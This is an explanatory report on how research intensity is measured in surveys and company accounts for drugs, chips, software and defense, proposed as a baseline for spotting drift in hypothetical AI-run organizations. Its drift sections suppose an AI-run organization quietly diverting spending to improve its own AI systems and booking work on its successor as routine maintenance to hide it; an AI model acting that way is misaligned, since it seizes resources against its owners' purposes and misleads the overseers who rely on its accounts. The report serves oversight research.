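# Research and development intensity across industries as a baseline for AI organizations

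## What research intensity measures and why AI-run organizations would be judged by it

Research intensity is the share of its revenue that an organization spends on research and development. A drug maker that sells 10 billion dollars of medicine in a year and spends 2 billion on research has a research intensity of 20 percent. Economists and investors use the measure to compare how heavily firms invest in new products and methods. Governments collect the underlying data. The US National Science Foundation, for example, has cosponsored a yearly survey of business research since 1953.

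AI systems already do much of the work inside the companies that build them, and they may one day run whole organizations. Owners and regulators would then want some outward sign that such an organization had stopped working for them. One possible sign is an unusual rise in what it spends on developing itself. The usefulness of this sign depends partly on what research intensity measures, which varies with the accounting.

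### What goes into the ratio

Research spending covers both research and the development of products and processes. Statistical offices decide what counts with the help of the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a handbook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries. An activity qualifies if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible, which means roughly that others could use the result or repeat the work. Looking for a way to train an AI model on half the usual data would qualify, but writing routine software by a known method would not, because the work is not novel and its outcome is not uncertain.

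Most business R&D is close to the market. According to *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, a summary of the 2023 survey from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, development made up 79 percent of business R&D in the United States. Basic research, which has no immediate commercial purpose, made up 6 percent.

The formula is:

research intensity = research spending ÷ revenue, both for the same period

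NCSES defines research intensity as the cost of the research a company performs in the United States, whoever pays for it, divided by the company's domestic net sales. The research figure therefore excludes work that the company pays an outside laboratory to do. It also excludes the purchase price of research equipment but includes depreciation on that equipment (the price spread over the years of its use). In 2023, companies that performed or funded research had an overall intensity of 5.1 percent, based on 722 billion dollars of research and roughly 14 trillion dollars of sales.

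Dividing research spending by revenue makes firms of different sizes comparable. A firm with sales of 10,000 that spends 500 on research spends fifty times as much as a firm with sales of 100 that spends 10, but the larger firm's research intensity is 5 percent and the smaller firm's is 10 percent. Research intensity still varies with size. In the 2023 survey, it was 11 percent for companies with 10 to 249 domestic employees and 4.6 percent for those with 25,000 or more. A young firm may have a large research staff and almost nothing to sell yet, which raises its ratio for reasons that have little to do with its priorities.

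### One firm, counted several ways

An invented firm has revenue of 1,000 and spends 150 of its own money on research. The revenue includes 100 from a customer for contract research, which costs the firm 100 to carry out. The firm also buys research equipment for 80 and depreciates it evenly over four years, so this year's charge is 20. Neither the 150 nor the 100 spent on the contract includes anything for the equipment. The firm's operating expense, the total cost of running the business for the year including research and depreciation, is 800.

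| What counts as research | Amount | Share of revenue | Share of operating expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-funded research | 150 | 15.0% | 18.8% |
| Own-funded research and depreciation | 170 | 17.0% | 21.3% |
| Own-funded and customer-funded research | 250 | 25.0% | 31.3% |
| Own-funded and customer-funded research, and depreciation | 270 | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Own-funded and customer-funded research, and the full price of the equipment | 330 | 33.0% | 38.4% |

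The last figure in the right-hand column uses an operating expense of 860, because counting the whole 80 at once also means replacing the 20 of depreciation in the denominator with 80. The firm does the same things in every row, but its research intensity ranges from 15 to 33 percent. The NCSES survey method would give 27 percent.

Customer-funded research makes the largest difference. It is real research that the firm learns from, but the customer chose to buy it. Someone who wants to know what the firm does with its own money would leave the contract out of both the numerator and the denominator, which gives 150/900, or 16.7 percent.

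Equipment causes a subtler timing problem. If the firm buys 80 of equipment every year, depreciation rises from 20 to 40 to 60 to 80, and equals yearly purchases from the fourth year on. While purchases are growing, though, depreciation stays below them, so a firm that is expanding rapidly looks less research-intensive than its cash payments would suggest. An organization that had begun to enlarge itself would be in that phase.

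The choice of denominator matters as much. Suppose the firm's revenue falls to 500 while its spending stays the same. Own-funded research rises from 15 to 30 percent of revenue but stays at 18.8 percent of operating expense. If revenue instead holds at 1,000 and the firm borrows money to double every item in its budget, research also rises to 30 percent of revenue and is still 18.8 percent of operating expense. An overseer has reason to calculate both ratios, because the share of operating expense better shows how an organization divides its spending, and the share of revenue better shows whether it is outrunning what it earns.

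### AI-run organizations and drift

An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make most operating and budget decisions, such as what to sell, which suppliers to pay and how much to set aside for research. Humans may still own it and sit on its board. The term does not cover today's AI developers, the companies that build and sell AI models, because people run them. A company outside the AI industry, such as a freight broker, could be AI-run if AI systems set its prices, signed its contracts and drew up its budget.

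Drift is an organization's gradual departure from the purposes that its human owners or overseers set. It is hard to catch because it is gradual. If the freight broker moves another one percent of its revenue each year from customer service to improving its own scheduling model, each change can have a plausible business reason, but after ten years the company spends a tenth of its revenue on something its owners never asked for. This is self-improvement spending, the part of research spending that goes to improving the organization's own AI systems.

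No AI-run organization has published accounts, so any account of how one would behave is conjecture.

### The argument for watching the ratio

The case for treating research intensity as a warning sign has three premises. An organization that has begun to serve itself would put more into its own growth, outsiders can observe spending more easily than motives, and other industries give an overseer a normal range for spotting unusual ratios.

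The premise about growth rests on what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that greater capability and more resources help with almost any goal, so an agent has reason to seek them whatever it ultimately wants. Economists describe a similar tendency in managers who expand a firm past the point that benefits its shareholders. Both ideas concern the direction of the change but not its size, which nobody has yet measured in an AI-run organization.

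The objection is that loyal organizations also spend heavily on improving their own AI systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed the registration document for its public share offering in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core business plan in that filing as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own more capable successors. He also reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If he is right, investors in such a company are paying for heavy self-improvement spending, and competition alone would lead to it. Drift could also take forms that don't affect the research budget, such as hoarding cash or buying data centers. Research intensity can also miss changes within the research budget. If the invented firm shifts 50 of its 150 from product research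 to improving its own AI systems, its research intensity remains 15 percent. Self-improvement spending would be a more informative measure, but it requires a finer breakdown than the formula does.

Spending is easier to verify than motive. An auditor can match invoices, payroll and bank records against one another, but no comparable record exists of what an AI system is aiming at. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for tracking how far AI takes over AI research, adds that AI systems' work is easier to audit than the same work by people because the systems produce extensive logs and written intermediate reasoning. It also notes that they can be monitored continuously, which would be unacceptable for human staff.

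Outsiders, however, often do not get to see what they could in principle observe. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Official statistics have a milder version of this problem. NCSES gives companies guidance on net sales but leaves each to work out its own figure, and 71 percent of the companies within the scope of the 2023 survey met its standard for a complete response. The problem would be worse in an AI-run organization, because the AI system being judged might also keep the books. The line between research and ordinary operations is a matter of judgment, so the system could record a year of work on its own successor as software maintenance without forging anything. Outsiders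 could therefore judge such an organization more reliably if an auditor saw the underlying records than if it reported only a single total.

Decades of surveys support the premise about other industries. But "normal" can mean anything from the 5.1 percent average to about a quarter of sales among American semiconductor firms, so the choice of comparison can settle the verdict in advance. Even if every industry had the same ratio, that ratio would come from organizations that people run and largely staff, and AI-run research would have different costs. Chan and colleagues propose tracking computing costs as a percentage of total spending on AI research, because a rising share could be a sign that machines are replacing researchers. Such a replacement could raise or lower research intensity without any drift. If AI systems did the invented firm's research for 50 instead of 150, its ratio would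 fall from 15 to 5 percent with no less research done. If cheaper research made many more projects worthwhile, the ratio might rise well above 15 percent.

Chan and colleagues conclude that no single measure tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and that the measures are most useful together. For instance, a rise in the use of AI for high-stakes decisions is more worrying if defects in AI-generated research rise at the same time. They write about automation and its oversight and do not propose a test for drift, but their advice applies there too. An unexplained rise in research intensity would be a good reason to ask where the money is going, but poor evidence of drift until someone found out.

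### How much research AI systems lead today

The nearest present-day evidence comes from AI developers, where people still run the company but AI systems do a growing part of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), and how the company allocates its computing power.

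Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, the AI collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. Because a person still writes the prompt at AL4, the 26 percent does not measure the share of research decisions, let alone budget decisions, that Claude makes.

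According to the same release, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety work. Within AI-driven research, the share was about 12 percent. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and computing power an imperfect measure, since some safety research relies more on people. An overseer would want similar figures for self-improvement spending, in money and for a full year.

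OpenAI instead measures how often its agents finish a research task unaided. *Research acceleration*, its November 2026 update, estimates that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026).

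Ideas still come mostly from people. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who handle the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind the GPT-6 Astra model. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a different limit at Anthropic, where human code review has become the new bottleneck as Claude writes code faster.

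According to OpenAI, its median researcher used 2,400 dollars' worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices it charges outside customers. Over 250 working days, that rate would come to 600,000 dollars a person. But OpenAI pays only for the computing power, which may cost far less. An AI-run organization that used its own models for research would also have to choose an internal price for them, and that choice could greatly raise or lower its research intensity.

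None of these self-reported figures has been independently checked. Anthropic compiled its index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures from within the company.

Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes the closest thing to outside scrutiny so far, a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR studied internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mainly because of AI assistance. This estimate measures pace, not the share of work that Claude leads. Anthropic redacted parts of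 the report. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

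## What official surveys and company accounts report for drugs, chips and software

Official surveys put the research intensity of American makers of semiconductors and other electronic products at 25.8 percent in 2023. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, reported 14.2 percent for the financial year that covered most of 2023. Both figures are correct, because official surveys and company accounts measure different things under the same name. An overseer who wants a benchmark for an AI-run organization needs to know which kind of figure they are using.

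### The American survey

The American figures come from the annual Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey. NCSES sponsors it jointly with the Census Bureau, which collects the answers. The law requires companies to respond and the bureau to keep their answers confidential, so the survey publishes ratios for industries but never for named firms.

The survey covers for-profit companies outside farming, publicly traded or not, with at least ten paid employees in the United States. Only about 32,000 of the 1,157,000 such companies in 2023 had a record of doing research, so a plain random sample would have reached mostly companies with nothing to report. NCSES therefore sampled the two groups separately, taking about 21,000 of the companies with a research record and about 25,000 of the others. It automatically included the companies with the largest research budgets and payrolls.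 It weighted the other sampled companies according to their chance of selection, so a company with a 1-in-250 chance stands for 250 companies in the totals.

This design makes the sampling error very small. The relative standard error on total research spending (the standard error as a share of the estimate) was 0.27 percent in 2023. The accuracy of companies' answers is a bigger concern. The firms that responded made up 94 percent of the group with a research record, measured by size, but only 70 percent of the estimated research total comes from figures companies reported or equivalent sources. Statisticians estimated the rest from other data or by giving more weight to the firms that responded.

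Some errors come from how firms keep their books. NCSES found contract research organizations and federal contractors that reported little or no research, although its analysts expected large amounts. These firms had recorded their work for customers as a cost of sales. The analysts could ask the largest firms to resubmit only because they already had a rough idea of what each should have reported.

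NCSES counts researchers' salaries and the overhead that clearly belongs to research. It leaves out market research, quality control, prospecting for oil or minerals, and routine product testing, unless the testing is an integral part of a research project. Companies apply these rules themselves, and their interpretations can change. In the 2023 survey, some respondents dropped spending that they had reported in earlier years but that did not meet the definition. According to NCSES, this lowered the 2023 total by a meaningful amount. NCSES did not revise the earlier years, so the 2023 ratios are probably a little lower than they would have been if companies had reported as they did in 2022.

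In the 2023 NCSES survey, companies paid for 635 billion of the 722 billion dollars of research themselves, and 86 billion came from other American companies, foreign companies, the federal government and a few smaller sources. Counting only the research that companies funded themselves would lower overall research intensity from 5.1 to about 4.5 percent. The difference is much larger in aerospace and defense, where the government pays for much of the work.

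The survey counts depreciation on research equipment rather than the purchase price, but this makes little difference for the economy as a whole. In 2023, companies spent 38 billion dollars on buildings, equipment, software and other long-lived assets for research and recorded 26.6 billion dollars of depreciation on such assets. Counting purchases instead of depreciation would raise overall R&D intensity only from 5.1 to 5.2 percent. The difference matters more for a single firm that is expanding rapidly.

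The denominator, "domestic net sales", may include revenue earned abroad. It covers sales from the United States to foreign customers and to a company's own foreign subsidiaries, but the notes to the results also list revenue from foreign operations and subsidiaries. To the extent that companies include this foreign revenue, the survey divides American research spending by something closer to worldwide sales, and the ratio is too low.

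### The 2023 ratios and how dated they are

Manufacturers had an overall research intensity of 5.5 percent. The figure was 25.8 percent for semiconductors and other electronic products and 17.8 percent for pharmaceuticals and medicines. Outside manufacturing, the average was 4.8 percent. Software publishers had an intensity of 14.6 percent, and computer systems design, which includes firms that build and run systems for clients, had 11.8 percent.

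Scientific research and development services had a ratio of 21.5 percent, even though firms in this industry, such as contract laboratories, specialize in research. The ratio is probably this low partly because firms tend to book customers' research as a cost of sales, a known measurement problem that NCSES associates with this industry in particular. The firms also sell other services, and all their sales count in the denominator. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much of such a firm's effort goes into research, and the same caution would apply to an AI-run organization classified here because it sells research.

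NCSES scheduled the 2024 results for release on 29 October 2026. *Useful Stats*, a series from SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows innovation policy, gives a 2024 total of 765 billion dollars and calls it a 6.9 percent increase over 2023. The increase is 6.0 percent when measured against the 722 billion that NCSES published for 2023. SSTI may have used a revised 2023 figure or a different series. NCSES has also published a 2024 estimate in its national statistics, but it is based on what companies projected when they answered the 2023 survey, so it is weaker evidence than a count. SSTI gives no ratios by industry, so the ratios here are for 2023.

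IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026) reports on a quarterly OECD tracker of 60 of the world's largest corporate research spenders. After inflation, their research spending was 13.9 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. It grew by 23 percent in software and computer services and by 20 percent in IT hardware and electronics, but by only 2 percent in life sciences. Research intensity rises only if spending grows faster than sales, and chip sales have grown very quickly.

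### Company accounts and the European Scoreboard

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre publishes the *EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard* every year, ranking the 2,000 companies worldwide that spend the most on research. The figures come from audited annual reports, so an outside accountant has checked the totals, though not necessarily the judgment about what counts as research.

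The compilers treat a parent company and all its subsidiaries as one group, wherever they operate. They count research the group funds itself, including work it contracts out, but not research that customers pay for. They divide this spending by the group's worldwide sales. A sector's ratio is the total research spending of its groups divided by their total sales, so the largest groups count most.

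Choosing companies by the size of their research budgets also affects the sector's ratio of research spending to sales. A large manufacturer of cheap generic drugs may sell a lot but do too little research to make the list, and leaving it out raises the ratio. A young biotechnology firm with ten scientists and no product is also left out, which lowers the ratio slightly.

The table compares the ratios from the NCSES survey with ratios calculated the same way from the 2023 accounts of nine large American companies, three from each industry. "Combined" means the three companies' total research spending divided by their total revenue.

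| Industry | NCSES survey, 2023 | Three companies combined, fiscal 2023 | Each company, fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 17.8% | 33.1% | Merck 50.8%, Eli Lilly 27.3%, Pfizer 18.3% |
| Semiconductors | 25.8% | 20.0% | Intel 29.6%, Nvidia 14.2%, Texas Instruments 10.6% |
| Software | 14.6% | 14.0% | Adobe 17.9%, Oracle 17.3%, Microsoft 12.8% |

The nine companies are not a representative sample, and their financial years differ. Microsoft's ended in June 2023 and Nvidia's in January 2024. The table still shows that the survey and company accounts can produce different figures. The two nearly agree for software, but this is partly a coincidence, because Microsoft's revenue is three times that of Oracle and Adobe together and pulls the combined figure toward its own. A plain average of the three software companies would be 16 percent. The survey figure is higher for chips,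 and the accounts figure is much higher for drugs.

Some of these ratios changed sharply in the next year's accounts. Merck's fell from 50.8 to 28.0 percent. Nvidia's research spending rose by about half, but its revenue more than doubled, so its ratio fell to 9.9 percent. Intel's ratio rose to 31.2 percent because its research budget grew slightly and its sales fell slightly. The ratios for Pfizer, at 17.0 percent, and Adobe, at 18.3 percent, hardly changed.

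### Domestic and worldwide activity

Geography is the most general reason that surveys and company accounts disagree. Suppose a chip designer has worldwide revenue of 1,000 and spends 150 on research, of which 120 goes to laboratories in the United States. Its American operations book sales of 500, and subsidiaries abroad book the rest. Its accounts show a research intensity of 15 percent. If it strictly reports domestic sales in the survey, the ratio there is 120/500, or 24 percent. The survey ratio is higher because it covers only domestic research and sales, and the company does most of its research at home but makes half of its sales abroad. A company with its laboratories abroad and its customers at home would have a lower ratio in the survey than in its accounts.

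This probably explains some of the gap in the table between the survey's 25.8 percent for chips and the lower combined figure from the company accounts, since American chip companies sell heavily abroad. The choice of companies also matters. Replacing Texas Instruments with a second company that had Intel's figures would raise the combined figure to about 24 percent.

Foreign ownership complicates the count further. NCSES instructs the American subsidiary of a foreign company to report only its own operations and to treat its owners as unrelated. If a Swiss drug maker pays its subsidiary in New Jersey to run a laboratory, the subsidiary reports the work as customer-funded research. The same work appears as own-funded research in the Swiss group's accounts, and therefore in the Scoreboard. Adding the two sources together would count it twice. In the 2023 survey, foreign companies, mostly parents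 of American subsidiaries, paid for 26 billion dollars of research, including 9 billion in pharmaceuticals.

One NCSES table, *Worldwide R&D paid for by the company and performed by the company and others*, comes closer to company accounts. It covers 2008 to 2023, sorts spending by business activity, and includes research that companies hired others to do, at home or abroad. This makes it the better official figure to compare with an annual report, but it gives amounts of money, so an analyst would need matching worldwide sales to calculate R&D intensity.

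### One industry for each company

NCSES and the Scoreboard's compilers each assign all of a company's research and sales to a single industry, but they choose the industry differently. NCSES picks the line of business in which the company does the most research in the United States. The compilers use a commercial classification, also used by stock market analysts, that places a company mainly by which business its revenue comes from.

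For example, a company might sell groceries online and also sell software. It has sales of 900 from groceries and 100 from software, and it spends 20 on software research and 10 on research to improve its warehouses. Its software business has a research intensity of 20 percent, but the company as a whole spends 30 on research against sales of 1,000, or 3 percent. NCSES would classify the whole company as a software publisher because it does more research on software than on warehouses. By revenue, it would be a retailer, and 3 percent is high for a grocer.

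One such company can distort an industry's ratio. If the software industry otherwise consisted of 20 firms, each with sales of 100 and research of 20, its ratio would be 20 percent. Adding the grocer brings total research to 430 and total sales to 3,000, which lowers the ratio to 14.3 percent even though no software firm has cut its research.

NCSES reduces the distortion that comes from assigning a diversified company to a single industry. Its staff check the business codes that large research performers report and correct some of them. Some companies with decentralized records may let their operating units answer separately, and NCSES then tabulates each unit on its own. The survey also asks companies to split their research by business line, but this cannot fully correct the published ratios, which divide by sales for whole companies or reporting units. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders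 from finding out which industry any one conglomerate was assigned to.

The industry of the freight broker from the earlier example would be similarly uncertain. If AI systems ran it and it spent more on improving its scheduling model than on any other research, the survey method could classify it as a software company, and a research intensity of 10 percent looks modest in software. Its revenue would make it a freight company, and 10 percent would look unusually high. An organization whose spending had drifted toward research could therefore be compared with a more research-intensive industry because of that drift, which would make the drift harder to notice.

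### Bought-in drug research

Drug companies buy much of their research from others, and official surveys and company accounts record these purchases differently. When a drug maker hires a contract laboratory to run a clinical trial, NCSES credits the research to the laboratory, often under scientific research services, while the drug maker's accounts record the fee as a research expense. In 2023, American companies paid for $28 billion of research at other companies, and $19 billion of that went to scientific research services.

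Purchases of whole firms make a larger difference. Under American accounting rules, a company that buys a firm whose value lies almost entirely in one unfinished drug usually records the drug's price as an expense immediately. If it buys a working business with several products, it records the unfinished research as an asset. Merck's research intensity of 50.8 percent for 2023 reflects this rule. Its research spending of 30.5 billion dollars included 10.2 billion for the purchase of Prometheus Biosciences, which was developing a treatment for bowel disease, and an upfront payment of 5.5 billion to the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo for a partnership on cancer drugs. Without those two items, Merck's research intensity would have been 24.7 percent.

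Eli Lilly puts such purchases on a separate line of its income statement. It reported research spending of 9.3 billion dollars for 2023, which gives the 27.3 percent in the table, and another 3.8 billion for unfinished research that it had acquired. Including both would raise its ratio to 38.4 percent. Merck appears almost twice as research-intensive as Lilly in 2023 if only the lines labeled "research and development" are compared. When acquired research is counted for both companies, Merck's ratio is 50.8 percent and the gap is about half as wide.

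Whether to include these purchases depends on the question. They are part of what a drug company spends to maintain a supply of new medicines, but they are irregular, and a single acquisition can double the ratio for one year without affecting the next. A test for drift that compared each year's ratio with the last would have flagged Merck in 2023, but anyone who read the notes to the accounts would have seen within a few minutes that acquisitions explained the increase.

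### Software costs recorded as assets

Software companies can record some of what they spend on writing code as an asset. Under American rules, a company developing software to sell must expense its costs until the product is technically feasible. It records the costs from then until release as an asset, which it expenses gradually. Feasibility often comes late, so many software companies record little as an asset. The rules let companies record more of the development cost as an asset for software they use themselves or offer as an online service. International standards, which European companies follow, require companies to expense research but to record development costs as an asset once a project passes certain tests, including technical feasibility.

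A company with revenue of 1,000 might spend 200 a year on developing software and record 60 of it as an asset, to be charged as an expense over three years. Its research expense line is then 140, or 14 percent of revenue. The charges for these assets total 20 in the first year, 40 in the second and 60 from the third year on. Many companies include them in the cost of sales, so the research line stays at 14 percent. If the company includes them in research instead, the ratio rises from 16 to 20 percent over three years, even though the company's activities haven't changed.

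The Scoreboard adjusts for this effect by adding newly recorded development costs to the research expense and subtracting the gradual charges for past ones. The example company would then show 20 percent every year, provided it discloses the amounts. NCSES treats software like equipment when a company records it as an asset for use in its research operations.

Some company accounts don't separate research from operations. Amazon reports one line called "technology and infrastructure", which was 85.6 billion dollars in 2023, or 14.9 percent of its sales. The line includes both the pay of people who develop new products and the cost of running the data centers that serve customers, so an outsider can't tell how much of it is research. Outsiders would have the same difficulty with the accounts of an AI-run organization whose systems served customers and trained their successors on the same computers.

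### Matching the figure to the question

The survey ratio is the right measure of how much research takes place in an American industry relative to the sales that companies report there. It includes private companies, its definitions are consistent at least within one year, and a government can see the individual answers. It is a weak guide to how any one company spends its money, because it leaves out the company's foreign laboratories and the outside researchers it hires, and includes research that customers ordered.

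Company accounts are better for measuring how much of its income an organization chooses to put into research. The closest measure is own-funded worldwide research divided by worldwide revenue, with software costs added back and acquired research shown separately. Compiling it firm by firm takes work, and it leaves out companies that publish no accounts. The US government's survey could therefore cover a private AI-run organization that this measure misses.

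The two methods also differ in how they treat payments to outside developers for model training, which could matter a great deal for drift. If an AI-run organization paid an AI developer to train a better model for it, NCSES would not count the payment as research that the organization performed, so its survey ratio could stay at zero while it spent heavily on its own improvement. The organization's accounts might record the payment as research or as a software subscription. An overseer who relied on either published figure would also need the contracts.

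## What defense contract records show

Customers order much of the research that defense contractors do, and counting it can more than double the contractors' research intensity. The split between ordered and self-chosen research also matters for detecting drift, because an organization that had begun to serve its own ends would be more likely to show it in the research it chose.

A new fighter aircraft can take more than a decade to develop, and only governments will buy it. Few companies would risk their own money on such a project, so the government usually pays a contractor to develop the aircraft and buys the finished planes under later contracts. The contractor's own research budget goes to improving existing products and preparing for the next competition.

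### Aerospace in the American survey

The closest category to defense in the NCSES survey is aerospace, which covers aircraft, missiles and spacecraft. The match is imperfect because aerospace includes airliners and leaves out warships and companies that mainly develop radar and navigation equipment.

In 2023, aerospace companies paid for $15.0 billion of the research they performed in the United States, and outside funders paid for the other $22.6 billion. The federal government provided $19 billion of the outside funding, more than half of what it paid all American businesses for research. The research the companies funded themselves equaled 4.1 percent of their $371 billion in domestic sales, and all the research they performed equaled 10.2 percent.

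| Industry, 2023 | Own-funded research as a share of sales | Research paid for by others as a share of sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 4.1% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Radar, navigation and guidance instruments | 7.8% | 7.0% | 14.8% |
| Scientific research services | 4.5% | 17.0% | 21.5% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 16.2% | 1.7% | 17.8% |
| Semiconductors | 24.1% | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| Software publishers | 14.4% | 0.1% | 14.6% |
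| All industries | 4.5% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

These ratios combine three sets of NCSES figures: *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*, *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company* and *Worldwide, domestic, and foreign sales for companies located in the United States*. Because of rounding, some rows do not add up exactly.

The ranking of industries by research intensity depends on whether research paid for by customers is counted. When it is, scientific research services companies spend a larger share of their sales on research than pharmaceutical companies do. When only the companies' own money is counted, they spend about the same share as aerospace companies. Excluding customers' research money from aerospace sales as well raises that industry's own-funded ratio only to 4.3 percent. Aerospace companies with research programs of at least 100 million dollars paid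 for 90 percent of the industry's own-funded research.

The customer-funded ratio is less reliable. In NCSES's figures, it was 3.7 percent in 2019, 4.0 percent in 2021 and 6.5 percent in 2022. The amount of customer-funded R&D nearly doubled from 2021 to 2022, from $12.5 billion to $23.3 billion. For 2019 and 2021, NCSES estimated more than half of the total because companies did not supply it.

Figures for the missile and spacecraft part of the industry suggest another cause. Its customer-funded research rose from 1.0 to 6.3 billion dollars between 2021 and 2022, yet the ratio fell from 9.1 to 6.2 percent, which implies that the group's sales grew about ninefold in a year. It is more plausible that one or more large companies moved into the group, or that units of a company began to report separately, than that the existing companies grew that much. NCSES lists the way large defense contractors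 report federally funded research as a known source of error, but publishes no estimate of the error's size. The own-funded ratio looks steadier. It was 3.9 percent in NCSES's 2022 figures, which use a slightly wider definition that includes research companies paid others to do.

### What large contractors spend of their own money

Lockheed Martin's 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*) separates company-funded research, also called independent research and development, from customer-funded research. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35 fighter, reported 2.0 billion dollars of independent research for 2025, or 2.7 percent of its sales of about 75 billion dollars (Lockheed Martin, 2026). According to their 2024 accounts, Northrop Grumman, which builds the B-21 bomber, spent about 3 percent of sales on its own research, and General Dynamics, which builds submarines, tanks and business jets, spent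 a little over 1 percent.

All three are below the aerospace average of 4.1 percent. This is expected, because the average includes airliner makers, which have to pay for developing new models themselves. If Lockheed Martin's customers paid for research at the average aerospace rate, its total research intensity would be about 9 percent. The true figure could well be higher, since governments are its main customers.

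### How independent research works

Independent research and development is research that a contractor chooses to do without a contract or grant requiring it. U.S. procurement rules let the contractor treat the cost as overhead, like rent, and spread it over all its contracts.

Suppose a contractor does work costing 1,000 in a year, 600 of it for the government under contracts that reimburse costs and 400 for commercial customers. The contractor also spends 30 on independent research, so it adds 3 percent to the cost of each contract. The government then pays 18 of the 30, and the prices charged to commercial customers have to cover the other 12. The contractor is less certain to recover its research spending under a fixed-price contract. It can include the 3 percent in the estimate used to negotiate the price, but it bears any later difference between price and cost.

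"Company-funded" is therefore a loose description. Lockheed Martin decides what to study, but its customers repay much of the cost. The 2.7 percent better measures how much research the company chooses to do than how much that research costs its shareholders.

The arrangement gives the government ideas it did not think to request and keeps its suppliers competitive. It also means taxpayers pay for projects no official selected. Defense rules have dealt with this by requiring large contractors to report their projects and limiting repayment to research of potential interest to the department.

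### How contractors divided their cash

The Department of Defense's *Defense Contract Finance Study*, published in 2023, suggests that contractors do not do much independent research even when customers repay it. The department began the study at the end of 2019, after the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended a full assessment of how contract payments and profit policies affect the defense industry. According to GAO's *Contract Financing*, the department had last assessed its contract financing policies in 1985. Three universities and a federally funded research center did the main analyses, according to the department's announcement.

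The study found that contractors' profit margins and cash generation improved from 2000–2009 to 2010–2019. The share of their spending that went to independent research and capital investment fell, while cash paid to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases rose by 73 percent. *Defense Industry Crying Wolf on Its Finances*, from the government spending watchdog POGO, contrasts this finding with contractors' claims that inflation, late spending bills and too little defense spending had left them unable to afford the investments the military needed. Army Technology's *US Pentagon must create a level playing field for subcontractors* quotes the study's conclusion that the industry associations' gloomy descriptions were "difficult to reconcile with defense industry financial data".

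The share can fall without contractors cutting research. Suppose a contractor spends 40 on research and equipment and 60 on shareholders in one decade. In the next, it spends 45 on research and equipment and 104 on shareholders, 73 percent more than shareholders received before. Research and equipment spending has risen, but its share has dropped from 40 to 30 percent. The study supports the claim that shareholders received most of the improvement, not the stronger claim that contractors abandoned research.

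Lockheed Martin's 2025 figures show a similar division. The company spent 2.0 billion dollars on independent research, 1.6 billion on capital investment, 3.1 billion on dividends and 3.0 billion on share repurchases. Shareholders received 63 percent of the total for these four items. A third of the research spending came in the last quarter, so an overseer who annualized one quarter's spending could be badly misled.

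FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025), a series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, shows that private research investment by aerospace manufacturers as a whole rose from 11.4 billion dollars in 2020 to 19.7 billion in 2024, before adjusting for inflation. Nearly all the growth came in 2022 and 2023. The series includes companies that build airliners and commercial rockets, so the rise may not have come from weapons makers. Its 2023 figure is also 4.4 billion dollars higher than the NCSES survey's total for research that companies funded themselves, so dividing it by NCSES sales would give a poor measure of research intensity.

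The study suggests that an organization serving itself will not always spend more on its own development, since the share spent on research fell while the owners gained. A government that wanted new weapons had reason to object, but shareholders did not. Whether such a change counts as drift depends on whose purposes the organization is supposed to serve. The same question would arise for an AI-run contractor, which would also have both owners and clients.

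### Research that national laboratories choose

Contractors run most of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The laboratories do research that the department and other agencies order, and they may also set aside part of their budgets for projects that their own staff propose, which the department calls Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). The practice goes back to the department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted the laboratories to choose some of their own work so that they could respond quickly to new science and keep their best people.

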